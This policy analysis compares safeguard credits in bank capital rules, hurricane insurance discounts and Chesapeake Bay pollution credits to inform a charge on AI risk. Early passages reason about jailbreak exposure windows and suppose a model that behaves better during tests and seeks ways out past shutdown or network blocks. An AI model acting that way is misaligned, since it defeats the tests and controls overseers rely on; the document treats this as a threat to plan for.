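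Suppose that a new universal jailbreak appears four times a year, at random, and that the developer finds and fixes each one in a weekly test. The safeguard is then broken 4 × (1/52) / 2, or about 4% of the time, so a 96% credit is correct for an attacker who tries once on a random day. But an attacker who is willing to wait a year has a 98% chance of seeing at least one opening. If this attacker needs only one answer, the safeguard removes about 2% of the risk.

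The 96% credit could also be too low. Each opening lasts half a week on average, which is of little use to an attacker who needs the model's help for months, so the weekly fix might be worth more than 96% against that attacker. The same two numbers are therefore consistent with almost any credit, depending on how long an attacker can wait and how much help the attack requires.

The failure rate of AI safeguards also doesn't stay constant. Pooling data from 99 plants makes sense because a diesel generator failing in Illinois doesn't make one in Louisiana more likely to fail. Attackers, however, share jailbreaks, and they work harder on a model that is more useful to them. A failure rate measured while a model is of little use to criminals could be far too low a year later, even if the safeguards haven't changed.

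A model that recognizes tests causes a related problem even without an outside attacker because, unlike a valve, it may behave better during a test than in normal use. If a model actively looks for ways out, the demands on even a shutdown system or a network block are no longer random. A regulator could keep the standard factors for accidental breakdowns of such systems, but would have to base the credit against deliberate attempts on tests by red teams that are free to choose when to attack.

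## Banks: capital charges that fell with claimed controls

Bank regulators trusted companies to judge their own safeguards far more than chemical engineers did. From the 2000s, regulators let large banks build their own models of losses from fraud, error and system failure, and adjust the results for the quality of their controls. A bank that rated its controls highly could hold less capital. In 2016 the regulators proposed abolishing these models, partly because nobody could compare the results.

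### Operational risk and the cost of capital

The Basel Committee is a group of central banks and supervisors whose standards national regulators write into their own rules. Regulators use risk-weighted assets (RWA) to set capital requirements. The committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* defines operational risk as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. Such losses can come from a trader who hides positions, a clerk who enters the wrong amount, a hacked payment system or a flood. Fines and legal settlements count, but damage to a bank's reputation does not.

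A bank's capital is, roughly, the part of its funding that comes from shareholders instead of depositors and lenders. Losses come out of capital first, so a bank with more capital can survive larger losses. Shareholders expect a higher return than lenders do, so capital costs a bank more than borrowing. If the difference is 8 cents per euro a year (an invented figure), a €1 billion capital requirement costs the bank an extra €80 million a year. A requirement that rises with risk therefore works like a risk-based charge, and a bank that persuades its supervisor that its risk is 20% lower saves €16 million a year.

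Unlike a tax, a capital requirement keeps the money in the bank, where it can absorb the losses the requirement is meant to cover. A credit that is too generous therefore leaves the bank with less capital when something goes wrong, as well as less reason to improve.

### How banks modeled their own losses

Basel II, the Basel Committee's 2004 capital standard, let banks calculate their capital for operational risk using simpler methods based on income or a more ambitious one called the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA). The Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* sets a standard comparable to holding enough capital to cover a year's operational losses with 99.9% confidence, meaning that losses should exceed that capital in only one year out of a thousand.

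The Committee did not specify a model, but it required each bank to combine four kinds of evidence: its own past losses, losses at other banks, experts' scenarios of severe losses, and "business environment and internal control factors". A bank needed at least five years of its own loss data, or three when it first adopted the approach.

To see how hard this is, suppose a bank suffers λ losses a year above some threshold u, and the chance that one of them exceeds a larger amount x is (u/x)^α. A lower α means that very large losses are more common. The loss that the bank should expect to exceed about once in a thousand years is then

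x = u × (1000 × λ)^(1/α)

This counts only the largest single loss, which tends to dominate a very bad year when losses are this uneven. Suppose the bank has had 10 losses a year above €1 million, so that it has 50 to work with after five years:

| Estimate of α | Once-in-a-thousand-years loss |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | €4.3 billion |
| 1.25 | €1.6 billion |
| 1.4 | €0.7 billion |

With 50 losses, a best estimate of 1.25 has a standard error of about 0.18, so the bank's data are compatible with all three rows. Two honest analysts could disagree by a factor of six about how much capital the bank needs.

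The Committee recognized this problem, noting that estimates based mainly on loss data could be unreliable where a bank had seen few losses but very large ones were possible. In such cases, scenarios and control factors could play a larger part. The bank's opinion of its own controls could therefore count most where there were the fewest losses to check it against.

### The credit for internal controls

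The Committee had sensible reasons for counting controls. Past losses reflect the bank as it was when they occurred. If a bank has since replaced a bad payment system, its loss record overstates its risk, and if it has let its controls decay, the record understates it. The Committee expected control factors to make estimates more forward-looking and quicker to reflect improvement and deterioration.

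It also required a bank to justify each factor as a meaningful driver of risk, express it as a verifiable number where possible, and explain how strongly its estimate responded to that factor. A bank that counted better controls also had to count the added risk from more complex activities or a larger volume of business. An AI regulator could copy that last rule by refusing to credit a new filter unless the developer also counted the new model's greater capabilities.

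Banks also had to avoid counting the same safeguard twice. A fraud filter installed three years ago has already reduced the losses in the data, so a further deduction for the filter would make the capital charge too low.

Most of the checking concerned the process. The bank's own reviewers and its supervisor examined each adjustment, auditors regularly reviewed the measurement system, and the supervisor or external auditors verified that the bank's own validation worked. The supervisor monitored a new model for a time before the bank could use it to set its capital. The bank had to use the model in its daily management, which made it harder to maintain a model purely for the regulator. Over time, the bank also had to compare its adjustments with actual losses.

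That comparison could provide little evidence about the largest losses. Suppose the bank in the example claims that new controls have halved the frequency of losses of every size. With α at 1.25, its once-in-a-thousand-years loss falls from about €1.6 billion to €0.9 billion, a 43% credit. Within a few years, a supervisor could see whether the bank was having 5 losses above €1 million a year instead of 10. But even before the new controls, losses above €100 million would have happened only about once in 32 years. If the controls catch typing errors but not dishonest traders, ordinary losses could halve while the risk of a huge one stayed the same.

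The Committee set no numerical limit on this credit and supplied no table of standard values.

### The credit for insurance

A bank could use insurance to reduce its capital requirement for operational risk by at most 20%. If the requirement was €1 billion and the bank's policies were worth €300 million in the model, the credit was €200 million.

Regulators had raised the possibility of an insurance credit in January 2001. According to *Insurance and Operational Risk*, a chapter published by Risk.net, they wanted to make sure that it rewarded real "risk reduction and transfer". The conditions they settled on address the ways a policy might fail to pay:

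- The insurer had to have a rating of at least A for its ability to pay claims, and be independent of the bank. If a bank insured itself through its own subsidiary, an outside reinsurer had to take on the risk.
- The policy had to run for at least a year at the start and require 90 days' notice of cancellation. The credit shrank during the policy's last year, reaching zero when 90 days remained.
- The policy could not exclude claims because a supervisor had intervened or the bank had failed, although it could exclude fines resulting from supervisory action.
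- The bank had to reduce the credit further for uncertainty about payment and for gaps between the policy's coverage and the bank's risks.

Most of these conditions are much easier to check than the effect of a control, because a supervisor can read the policy and look up the insurer's rating. Even so, regulators worked for more than two years to agree on the terms, according to Risk.net's *Basel provides guidance on the use of insurance as a mitigant*. The Basel Committee acknowledged in *Recognising the risk-mitigating impact of insurance in operational risk modelling* (2010) that the credit had raised "challenges and technical questions".

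The Committee's text thus capped the credit for insurance, which was easier to verify, but not the vaguer credit for controls, possibly because insurance leaves the chance of an accident unchanged, whereas better controls are supposed to reduce it. Insurance still helps keep a bank solvent, which is the purpose of bank capital. It would do less for a charge meant to prevent catastrophes, since a payout cannot undo the deaths from an epidemic.

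### Why the Committee gave up on the models

Regulators had expected banks' methods to converge "towards a narrower band" over time, according to a supervisory document that discusses the Committee's 2011 guidelines for the AMA. The document is on RegAlert, a site that collects regulatory texts.

Five years later, the Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed removing the AMA. The Committee wrote that the models' "inherent complexity" and a wide range of modeling practices had made capital figures more variable and harder to compare, and had "eroded confidence" in banks' capital ratios. The final standard followed in December 2017. According to the Committee's *Basel III* (2017), a main aim of the whole package was to reduce excessive variability in risk-weighted assets, after many people had lost faith in banks' reported ratios during the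 financial crisis.

Capital should differ between banks with different risks, so variation alone doesn't prove that the models were bad. But a supervisor comparing two banks with different capital requirements could not easily tell whether one was safer or had merely chosen a different curve for its largest losses. In the example above, that choice alone could change the requirement sixfold.

Some evidence suggests that models also tended to produce lower figures. The European Union's revised capital regulation (2024) cites the Committee's finding that internal models tend to underestimate risk and, on average, lead to lower capital requirements for the same exposures. That finding covers internal models in general, not just those for operational risk.

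BNP Paribas offers a more direct comparison. Risk.net's topic page *SMA* reports that the bank's operational risk charge rose 60% after it shelved an AMA model that had covered more than two thirds of its operational risk-weighted assets. If the charge on the remaining assets did not change, the charge on the modeled part rose by between 60% and 90%. The increase shows how much the model had reduced the bank's charge. It does not show which figure was more accurate, because the model may have understated the risk or its cruder replacement may have overstated it.

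The Committee did not accuse banks of gaming the control adjustments. It also did not separate the effect of the adjustments from that of other modeling choices, so it is unclear how much of the variation came from claims about controls. It is also unclear whether the credit made banks safer, since a lower capital figure could reflect better controls, a better argument or a different α.

The AMA made banks keep records of their losses, which remain useful under its replacement because it generally requires ten years of loss data. Banks without ten years of data can start with five, but the Committee does not expect former AMA banks to need that exception.

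### A charge based on size and past losses

The replacement starts from the business indicator, a measure of income and activity taken from the bank's accounts. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* sets the business component at 12% of the first €1 billion of this indicator, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of anything above that. A bank with an indicator of €35 billion has a business component of €5.37 billion.

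For banks above €1 billion, a multiplier based on past losses then adjusts the figure:

multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (loss component ÷ business component)^0.8)

The loss component is 15 times the bank's average yearly operational losses over the past ten years. The table applies the formula to a bank with a business component of €1 billion.

| Average yearly losses | Loss component ÷ business component | Multiplier | Capital required |
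|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.54 | €0.54 billion |
| €33 million | 0.5 | 0.83 | €0.83 billion |
| €67 million | 1 | 1.00 | €1.00 billion |
| €133 million | 2 | 1.24 | €1.24 billion |

The bank can no longer lower its capital requirement directly by describing its controls. If it installs a control that cuts its losses from €67 million to €33 million a year, its requirement falls by about 1.5% in the first year. The full reduction of 17% comes only after ten years, when the last of the old losses has left the average.

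The formula treats other precautions the same way. Insurance counts only once the insurer has paid a claim. Money spent on improvements after an accident does not count as part of the loss, so a bank at least isn't penalized for fixing the problem. A bank may ask its supervisor to drop old losses that are no longer relevant, such as those from a business it has sold, but the Committee says such exclusions should be rare.

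Banks could still be tempted to leave losses out of their records. The Committee therefore denies any discount to a bank whose records do not meet the required standards, and lets the supervisor impose a multiplier above 1.

### Countries that ignore past losses too

The Committee also lets national regulators set the multiplier to 1 for every bank, so that even past losses don't affect the capital charge. ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker*, from an association that studies operational risk, lists the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia among those doing this. Canada, Switzerland and Singapore use loss history, and India plans to.

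ORX summarizes the reasons given by Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority. Very large operational losses are rare and vary so much that one is generally a poor guide to the next. Old losses also become less relevant as a bank's business changes, yet the formula gives a loss from nine years ago the same weight as one from last year.

The authority also objected that the multiplier rises too slowly for banks with large losses. If the bank in the middle of the table, with average losses of €67 million, suffered one extra loss of €1 billion, its requirement would rise by about €335 million. A second loss of the same size would add only €223 million. The authority prefers to handle such cases through a separate process that reintroduces judgment but leaves it to supervisors, who can set additional capital for an individual bank.

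The United States has not finished its version. A 2023 proposal included the multiplier but did not let it fall below 1, so a bank's loss history could raise its charge but not lower it. The law firm Debevoise (2026) reported in March 2026 that regulators had issued a new proposal after a "significant backlash" against the first. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026) would remove internal models for operational risk at the largest banks. It would also drop the multiplier, according to *Basel III Endgame*, an analysis by the consultancy Onepoint.

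The new proposal would charge less for activities with historically lower operational risk, such as investment management, according to Simpson Thacher (2026), another law firm. Every firm in such a business would get that credit, even if it is badly run. Banking groups still think the charge is too high, and the Financial Services Forum (2026) argued in June that it partly duplicates the capital that banks already hold because of stress tests. On December 1, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026).

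### The case for keeping the credit

Many specialists thought the Committee had drawn the wrong lesson. In *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, Peters, Shevchenko, Hassani and a fourth author (2016) found the Committee's proposed formula unstable and insensitive to risk. They argued for keeping internal models but standardizing how banks build them. If the main problem was that banks modeled the same risk in different ways, common rules for the models might have fixed it without giving up on measuring risk.

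Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016), in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach*, tested the formula under hypothetical and realistic conditions. They found that its results generally varied more between banks than those of AMA models fitted to loss data, which undercuts the main argument for the change. They also objected that the formula did not link what managers do to how much capital the bank needs. The analysis came from risk staff at Intesa Sanpaolo and Credit Suisse, which had a stake in the outcome. Both papers examined the 2016 proposal, which the Committee revised before finalizing it.

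Risk.net's *Don't let the SMA kill op risk modelling* reports that Peter Sands, a former chief executive of Standard Chartered, similarly complained that the proposal gave banks few if any incentives to manage operational risk better. A charge based on income can rise when a bank earns more. HSBC's operational risk figure rose 14%, according to Risk.net's topic page, and a major reason was that the bank had earned more interest.

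The objection is right about the charge, but banks have other reasons to improve their controls. The bank that halves its losses from €67 million to €33 million saves €33 million a year whatever the regulator does. If each euro of capital costs it 8 cents a year, the eventual 17% reduction in its requirement saves about €14 million a year. The bank's own losses therefore provide most of the incentive, at least for ordinary accidents. The incentive is weaker for a loss large enough to destroy the bank, because depositors, other banks or taxpayers may bear part of it.

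An AI catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the company that built the system, so a charge that ignored safeguards would remove much more of a developer's reason to add them than of a bank's reason to add controls. This makes the Committee's decision to stop crediting controls a weaker precedent for AI than it first appears.

### Catastrophes that leave no loss record

Past losses would be an even worse basis for a charge on catastrophic AI risk than they are for rare bank losses. No developer has yet caused a catastrophe, so the formula would give every developer a multiplier of 0.54, a 46% discount, regardless of its safeguards.

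A longer wait would not help much. A developer with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe has a 99% chance of going ten years without one, and a developer with ten times the risk still has a 90% chance. Ten years without a catastrophe is therefore only weak evidence that a developer is the safer of the two, although the safer one should pay a tenth as much. The formula would raise the charge only after a catastrophe, when the developer might already be bankrupt. A single $1 trillion loss would produce a loss component of $1.5 trillion.

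A regulator could use records of smaller incidents instead, as banks do. But the British regulator's doubts about using one rare loss to predict another apply here too, because a false tip to the police reveals little about the risk of an engineered epidemic. Small AI incidents are also easier to miss than bank losses. A €10 million loss should eventually appear in a bank's accounts, where auditors can look for it. If an AI agent breaks into an outside system without doing visible damage, the developer's only record may be transcripts that nobody has read.

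## Hurricane insurance: discounts for stronger houses

Insurers that cover houses against hurricanes have two advantages over bank supervisors. An inspector can look in the attic at the metal straps that hold the roof to the walls, and eventually a storm tests those straps on thousands of houses at once. Florida has required discounts for such features since 2003 and Alabama since 2009. In Florida, owners collected large discounts for houses that were mostly no stronger than before. In Alabama, certified houses had far fewer claims than neighboring houses when a hurricane hit in 2020.

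### Pricing a roof strap

The Florida Statutes' *Residential property insurance; rate filings* (2025) requires insurers to offer "actuarially reasonable" discounts for features shown to reduce wind damage, such as stronger roofs and protected windows. The size of the discounts came from a computer simulation in Applied Research Associates' *Development of Loss Relativities for Wind Resistive Features of Residential Structures* (2002), which a state agency commissioned.

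The simulation covered more than 1,000 combinations of features at each of 31 locations. For each combination, it calculated the average yearly hurricane loss and divided it by the loss for a typical Florida house. According to RMS's *Study of Florida’s Windstorm Mitigation Credits* (2010), a review that the state commissioned from a catastrophe modeling firm, the results for suburban areas ran from 2.37 for the weakest house to 0.41 for the strongest. The insurance regulator then turned these ratios into discounts, starting from the weakest house:

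discount = 1 − (relative loss ÷ 2.37)

| House | Relative loss | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 2.37 | 0% |
| Typical | 1.00 | 58% |
| Strongest | 0.41 | 83% |

The regulator cut these values by half when insurers began using them in 2003, and required the full amounts from 2007.

The simulation modeled whole houses, so nobody had to assume that the features worked independently, as chemical engineers do when they multiply failure probabilities. The value of one feature can vary a lot. Armed Forces Insurance's *Notice of Hurricane Mitigation Discounts Available to Florida Homeowner Policyholders* gives a discount range of 4% to 52% for replacing "toe nails" (nails driven at an angle through the rafter into the wall) with metal clips.

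### From the inspector's form to the bill

The Florida Office of Insurance Regulation's *Premium Discounts for Hurricane Loss Mitigation* explains that to claim a discount, a homeowner hires a licensed inspector and takes the completed form to an insurance agent. On the current form, the regulator's *Uniform Mitigation Verification Inspection Form* (2026), the inspector records the weakest connection between roof and wall. A house with clips on most rafters and toe nails on the others is therefore generally classed as having toe nails. Shutters that look strong enough but have no documents to prove it go into a lower category.

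The Hartford's *Notice of Premium Discounts For Hurricane Loss Mitigation* (2024) gives the example of a homeowner who pays $1,995 a year, of which $808 covers hurricane wind. The discounts apply only to the $808. Clips take off at least 18%, or $145. Hurricane shutters take off at least 39%, or $315, which would lower the whole bill to $1,680. The discounts are not simply added together, and the most that any house can get is 89%, or $719. With that maximum discount, the owner pays $1,276, which is 36% less than the full premium.

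### Discounts without stronger houses

The regulator calculated discounts relative to the weakest house, but insurers applied them to a premium that already reflected the average house in the area. Suppose the wind premium is $1,000, which is also the expected loss for a typical house. The owner submits a form showing that the house is typical, gets 58% off and pays about $420. The expected loss is still $1,000. The discount would have been correct if the starting premium had been $2,370, the expected loss for the weakest house.

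The mistake also weakened the incentive to strengthen a house. Turning the typical house into the strongest kind would reduce the expected loss by $590. The owner would save that full amount with the correct starting premium, but only about $250 with the wrong one.

Insurers could have fixed this by raising their starting premiums, but an emergency rule initially stopped them. The state later lifted the rule, but an insurer then had to show how many of its discounts were for real improvements and how many were for features the houses had always had. RMS concluded that this effectively required inspecting every house the company insured.

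RMS estimated that about 20% of homeowners had had their homes inspected, but only 2% had strengthened them. In its model, the discounts were enough to explain the reported 20% drop in average premiums across the state. RMS expected that correcting the starting premiums would eventually lead 10% to 20% of owners to strengthen their homes, compared with at most 5% under the existing system.

Voluntary inspections added to the problem. Owners who asked for an inspection tended to have expensive, well-protected houses or to live in the most dangerous areas. The regulator read the law as allowing discounts but no surcharges, so an owner with a weak house had no reason to request one.

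An AI regulator would make the same mistake if it gave credit for filters already reflected in its starting charge. It would also need to examine every developer, including those that claim no credit.

### What the second inspections found

Citizens Property Insurance, the state-backed insurer of last resort, had a large stake in whether the forms were accurate. Hundley (2009), in *Citizens Property Insurance starts re-inspection program*, reported that about 400,000 of Citizens' 1 million policies had wind discounts worth a total of $700 million. Citizens first reinspected a few hundred properties and then expanded the program.

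| Results up to | Homes inspected | Premium raised | Premium lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | 1,500 | 64% | 12% |
| May 2011 | over 32,000 | 60% | 8% |
| July 2012 | over 247,000 | 74% | not reported |

The first row comes from Radey Law Firm's *Citizens Provides Reinspection Results* (2010), the second from Insurance Journal's *Mitigation Reviews Hike Premiums for Insureds of Florida Citizens* (2011), and the third from Insurance Journal's *Florida’s Citizens Promises Changes to Mitigation Savings Program* (2012). By July 2012 the inspections had added $154 million to premiums, or about $620 per home inspected.

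These reports do not show how much of this was fraud. Some of it was clearly honest error, because Citizens lowered the premium on about one home in ten, and those owners had nothing to gain from a false form. In the first 1,500 homes, the records for roof covering, roof deck, roof-to-wall connections and window protection were each wrong at least 40% of the time. The state also revised the form in January 2012, partway through the program, so some owners may have lost discounts because the inspector now needed different proof.

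Premium increases outnumbered reductions by more than five to one in the first batch. Lenient inspectors would produce that pattern, but so would the choice of homes, because Citizens started with houses that already had discounts. Even if inspectors' mistakes were random, correcting them would lower a large discount more often than raise it. The 74% therefore does not estimate the share of all Florida forms that were wrong.

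### Inspectors and their customers

The homeowner chooses and pays the inspector, and wants a discount. An inspector who reports toe nails where a competitor would report clips may get fewer recommendations. This can matter even without a bribe, because an inspector who cannot see every rafter has to make some judgment calls, and the customer is happy only with those that favor a discount.

Citizens had the opposite incentive. PropertyCasualty360 (2010) reported that Citizens planned to spend $41.4 million on inspections over two years and expected $143 million in extra premiums. The Miami Herald's *Citizens Insurance* called the program a "boon" to the insurer's bottom line. The free-market R Street Institute urged Citizens to continue the program. Its *Citizens makes changes to wind mitigation inspection program* argued that improper discounts were unfair to the three quarters of Floridians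 who were not Citizens customers. That argument has some force, but so does the concern about incentives. An assessor who earns more by finding faults may find too many, so a right to appeal is important.

Owners could appeal by sending photographs, permits and receipts, or by paying for another inspection, according to the Sun Sentinel's *Citizens revokes hurricane-proofing discounts*. In August 2012 Citizens also promised changes for owners who disputed the findings or upgraded their homes. Citizens was stricter when it could not schedule an inspection. PropertyCasualty360 (2011) counted 577 such properties, and Citizens removed the credits from all of them.

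Florida homeowners still hire their own inspectors, but the state has tightened the rules. The inspector must attach a photograph or document for each feature. A form expires after five years, or sooner if the owner makes material changes to the building or the insurer finds mistakes. An owner who knowingly submits a false form to get a discount commits a misdemeanor, and the inspector can face prosecution or disciplinary action. Citizens Property Insurance's *Wind Loss Mitigation Guide* (2026) notes that the revision that took effect in April 2026 requires more documentation.

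Penalties deter false claims only if somebody checks. In the Hartford example, a false claim of hurricane shutters would save the owner at least $1,575 over the five years that the form is valid. If the insurer re-inspected 1 house in 20 during that time, the penalty would have to exceed about $31,500 to make lying unprofitable on average. If it re-inspected half of them, about $3,150 would be enough. The same calculation applies to an AI developer, except that a false claim could save it hundreds of millions of dollars.

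### The FORTIFIED standard in Alabama

Alabama based its discounts on FORTIFIED, a voluntary construction standard from the Insurance Institute for Business and Home Safety (IBHS), an insurer-funded research organization. The lowest level, FORTIFIED Roof, requires stronger fastening, better roof edges and a sealed roof deck that keeps water out if the shingles blow off. Silver adds protection for windows and doors, and Gold adds strong, continuous connections from the roof to the foundation.

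A trained evaluator checks the work and collects evidence such as photographs, which IBHS reviews before it certifies the house. The owner or builder typically still pays the evaluator, but IBHS's review means they gain less from choosing a lenient one. Discounts can also shrink or end over time. Once the roof is more than five years old, Alabama's minimum discount on the wind premium falls from 50% to 40% for Gold certificates and from 35% to 20% for Roof certificates. In North Carolina, the insurer NCJUA-NCIUA requires owners with some certificates to get a new IBHS inspection every five years to keep the credit.

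### Hurricane Sally

Hurricane Sally reached the Alabama coast in September 2020 as a Category 2 storm, the first to hit a large number of FORTIFIED houses. The state required insurers to hand over their records. The Center for Risk and Insurance Research and the Alabama Department of Insurance (2025) analyzed 40,195 policies in *Performance of IBHS FORTIFIED Home Construction in Hurricane Sally*. Of these, 1,705 covered FORTIFIED Roof houses and 5,712 covered Gold houses.

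The researchers compared these houses with conventional ones in three ways. First, they compared simple averages. Then they excluded claims for fallen trees, which made up 46% of the total and which the standard is not meant to prevent. Finally, they matched each FORTIFIED house with the nearest conventional house within a quarter of a mile, so that both houses had faced almost the same wind and rain. The table shows how much less often FORTIFIED owners made claims, and how much smaller the claims were as a share of the home's value.

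| Comparison | Roof: fewer claims | Roof: smaller claims | Gold: fewer claims | Gold: smaller claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 56% | 20% | 70% | 40% |
| Without tree claims | 69% | 20% | 63% | 37% |
| Nearest neighbor, without tree claims | 73% | 15% | 76% | 24% |

In the nearest-neighbor comparison, insurers paid an average of $791 per FORTIFIED Roof policy, 76% less than the $3,341 they paid per conventional policy. For Gold the reduction was 81%. In the simple averages, the reductions were 62% for Roof and 77% for Gold. These are closer to what a discount should reflect, because insurers pay for tree damage too. All four reductions are well above the required discounts of 35% and 50% for newer roofs.

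This does not prove that the discounts are too low, since a premium has to cover expenses and many kinds of storm, not just one like Sally. The researchers also matched houses by location but not by roof age, which they left for later work. The first FORTIFIED houses were only about ten years old when Sally struck, so some of their advantage may come from having newer roofs.

Lars Powell, who led the research, said in a statement from the Oklahoma Insurance Department that the results match laboratory tests and models, so insurers can price discounts with more confidence without "another terrible loss". The match is loose, because the houses did better than the earlier estimates, which the study gives as a 20% to 50% reduction in expected wind losses. The storm confirmed that the standard works, but the exact size of the credit is still uncertain.

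### The same roof with a different inspector

Several towns and counties near the coast had adopted building codes almost identical to FORTIFIED, but left the checking to ordinary local inspectors. The study compared those houses with their nearest conventional neighbors as well, again without tree claims:

| House | Fewer claims | Reduction in average loss per policy |
|---|---|---|
| FORTIFIED Roof | 73% | 76% |
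| Built to the equivalent code | 34% | 20% |
| FORTIFIED Gold | 76% | 81% |
| Built to the equivalent code | 66% | 80% |

At the Roof level, requirements that were the same on paper produced about a quarter of the benefit. A regulator that credited the written standard would have given both groups the same discount.

The researchers could not test the obvious explanation, which is that FORTIFIED evaluators check every detail, while a local inspector on a tight schedule may arrive after the shingles cover the nails. This also would not explain why local inspection seemed to work at the Gold level. The researchers suggest that the towns with Gold codes may have had better inspectors, or that Roof work may be harder to inspect. The Gold result is also based on only 460 code-built houses with 27 claims.

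### Which rules need loss data

Citizens discovered that its records were wrong by comparing the form with the house, without needing a hurricane. Rules about who pays the assessor and what happens when an owner refuses access don't require loss data either, nor does Florida's rule of crediting only the weakest connection. Applied to AI, Florida's rule would mean basing the credit on the weakest route to a model, so that strong filters on a chat service would not earn a discount for an unfiltered API.

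The same is true of expiry dates, which the states around the Chesapeake Bay use for pollution credits. Five years would be far too long for an AI credit, which should also lapse after any material change, as Florida's form does.

Loss data matter for setting the size of the discount. Florida began with a simulation, and Applied Research Associates later checked an updated version against claims from the 2004 and 2005 hurricanes. Alabama set its discounts in 2009, waited 11 years for a storm that could test them and published the results almost five years after that. Without loss data, no one could have found out that local inspection had worked much less well for roofs.

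Without such data, an AI regulator would be safer setting credits below what its tests suggest. Alabama's experience indicates that cautious credits don't have to discourage everyone. Its discounts were smaller than the reductions in losses after Sally, yet the state has more than 53,000 FORTIFIED houses. However, grants paid for about 8,700 of them and probably helped create a market for the rest.

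## Chesapeake Bay: pollution credits based on a model

Around the Chesapeake Bay, on the US East Coast, states earn credit for farm practices that keep fertilizer and manure out of the water, but almost nobody measures how much each practice keeps out. The pollution washes off whole fields or seeps into groundwater, so there is no pipe to put a meter on. States report what farmers have done, and a computer model uses the reports to estimate pounds of pollution. By 2021, the model estimated that the states were 91% of the way to their goal for reducing phosphorus, but six of the nine main rivers that scientists monitor showed no long-term decline in phosphorus.

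### Credit without measurement

Nitrogen and phosphorus feed algae, which can leave the water with too little oxygen for fish and shellfish. In 2010 the EPA capped the amounts reaching the Bay at 214.9 million pounds of nitrogen and 13.3 million pounds of phosphorus a year, with a separate cap for sediment. The measures needed to meet the caps had to be in place by 2025. The Chesapeake Bay Program, a partnership of the EPA, six states and the District of Columbia, tracks progress.

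The Program's Scientific and Technical Advisory Committee (STAC) published an evaluation of the whole effort, in which Dennison, Easton and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Water Quality Goals in the Chesapeake Bay*, explain the accounting. Sewage plants have permits with numerical limits. The Clean Water Act rules out federal permits for most farm runoff, so states mostly offer farmers part of the cost of voluntary practices, such as growing a cover crop over the winter or planting a buffer strip beside a stream. For a typical practice, the state then earns

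credit = acres treated × average runoff per acre × percentage reduction

If farmers treat 1,000 acres with a practice rated to cut nitrogen runoff by 30%, and the average runoff is 20 pounds of nitrogen per acre, the state gets credit for 6,000 pounds a year. The model estimates this average for areas of about 20,000 acres from data such as fertilizer sales and livestock numbers. A state meets its obligation when the model calculates that it has enough practices in place, regardless of how much pollution is in the rivers at the time.

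### How a panel sets the percentage

The percentage comes from a panel of experts and plays the same role as effectiveness in a charge on AI risk. The Chesapeake Bay Program's *Protocol for the Development, Review, and Approval of Loading and Effectiveness Estimates* (2015) describes the process for deriving it.

Someone who wants credit for a new practice submits a definition of it and the available data. A working group has 90 days to decide whether the evidence justifies a full review. If it does, the group recruits a panel, whose members must disclose any financial interest in the result. State officials may serve on the panel even though their own state has pollution targets to meet.

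The panel grades each study as high, medium or low quality on six criteria, including whether other researchers have replicated it and whether it took place in the Bay's watershed. The panel treats studies in which a practice had no effect or made pollution worse the same as any others. Where data are limited, the panel may use its "best professional judgment", but it must explain how. It also recommends how long the credit should last.

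Three groups must then approve the panel's report. One reviews the science, another checks that states can track the practice without counting it twice, and the third compares the estimate with those for other practices. They can change the panel's recommendations over its objections, but the changes must be explained in a document that includes the original report.

The result is usually a single percentage for the whole watershed or a very large part of it. By 2023 the Program listed nearly 300 practices, up from about 60 that the National Academies counted in 2011. A single percentage can hide large differences between sites. Panels sometimes review studies in which the same practice removed over 90% of a pollutant in one place and increased it in another. Stephenson (2018), reporting on a STAC workshop, found that the Program had not documented this variation well.

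The Program also gives a commercial device the same credit as other devices of its type. This means the panels don't have to judge marketing claims, but a manufacturer earns no extra credit for a better design.

### Inspection and expiry

The panel's percentage applies only if the practice exists. In 2011, a National Academies committee could not tell how accurate the states' reports were, or even whether they were more likely to be too high or too low. In response, the Chesapeake Bay Program set common rules in *Strengthening Verification of Best Management Practices Implemented in the Chesapeake Bay Watershed* (2014).

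An initial inspection confirms that the practice is in place, and follow-up checks confirm that it is still there and working. Each practice earns credit for a limited period, after which the state must check it again or remove it from the data it submits. A practice can keep earning credit for as long as it passes these checks.

States can check a statistically valid sample instead of visiting every field, then apply the result to the rest. If 80% of the sampled buffers still work, a state with 10,000 acres of them might claim 8,000. States may also concentrate their checks on the practices that supply most of their credit. From the 2018 reporting cycle onward, the rules allowed credit only for practices with documented verification.

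A state also gets less credit when its records are poor. A cover crop can be credited with reducing nitrogen by 5% to 45%, depending on details such as the species and planting date. Federal records lacked those details, so the Program assigned cautious values to the cover crops in them. A state that wants more credit has to collect more details about what its farmers planted.

These checks have limits. The states verify their own practices, although the EPA reviews and audits their programs. Privacy law keeps many federal farm records confidential, so outsiders often see only totals. A larger limit is that even perfect inspections would not show how well a practice works. Verification covers only whether people have implemented it, as Brown (2013) pointed out in a presentation for the EPA. An inspector can confirm that a healthy strip of grass exists, just as an inspector in Florida can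 confirm that an attic has metal clips, but not whether the grass removes 30% of the nitrogen or 10%.

### What a 2:1 ratio corrects

Some states let a factory or sewage plant offset its pollution by buying credits from farms. EPA (2014) told the states to account for uncertainty when they calculate these credits, and the usual tool is an uncertainty ratio. According to Brown, the EPA's default ratio was 2:1 unless a state could justify another figure. At that ratio, a factory must buy two pounds of estimated farm reduction for each pound it discharges. Separate ratios can adjust for the location of the farm or the type of pollutant (Chesapeake Bay Program, 2013). EPA (2015) assumed that a credit would last no more than a year, so a factory must keep buying credits to offset continuing pollution.

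The table shows how much real reduction a factory gets under different kinds of error when it must offset 1,000 pounds of nitrogen. "Random error" means that each farm is equally likely to deliver half or one and a half times its estimated reduction, independently of the others. For 100 farms, the table gives the range that would contain about 95% of results.

| Error in the estimates | Real reduction at 1:1 | Real reduction at 2:1 |
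|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 lb | 2,000 lb |
| Random error, one farm | 500 or 1,500 lb | 1,000 or 3,000 lb |
| Random error, 100 farms | 900 to 1,100 lb | 1,800 to 2,200 lb |
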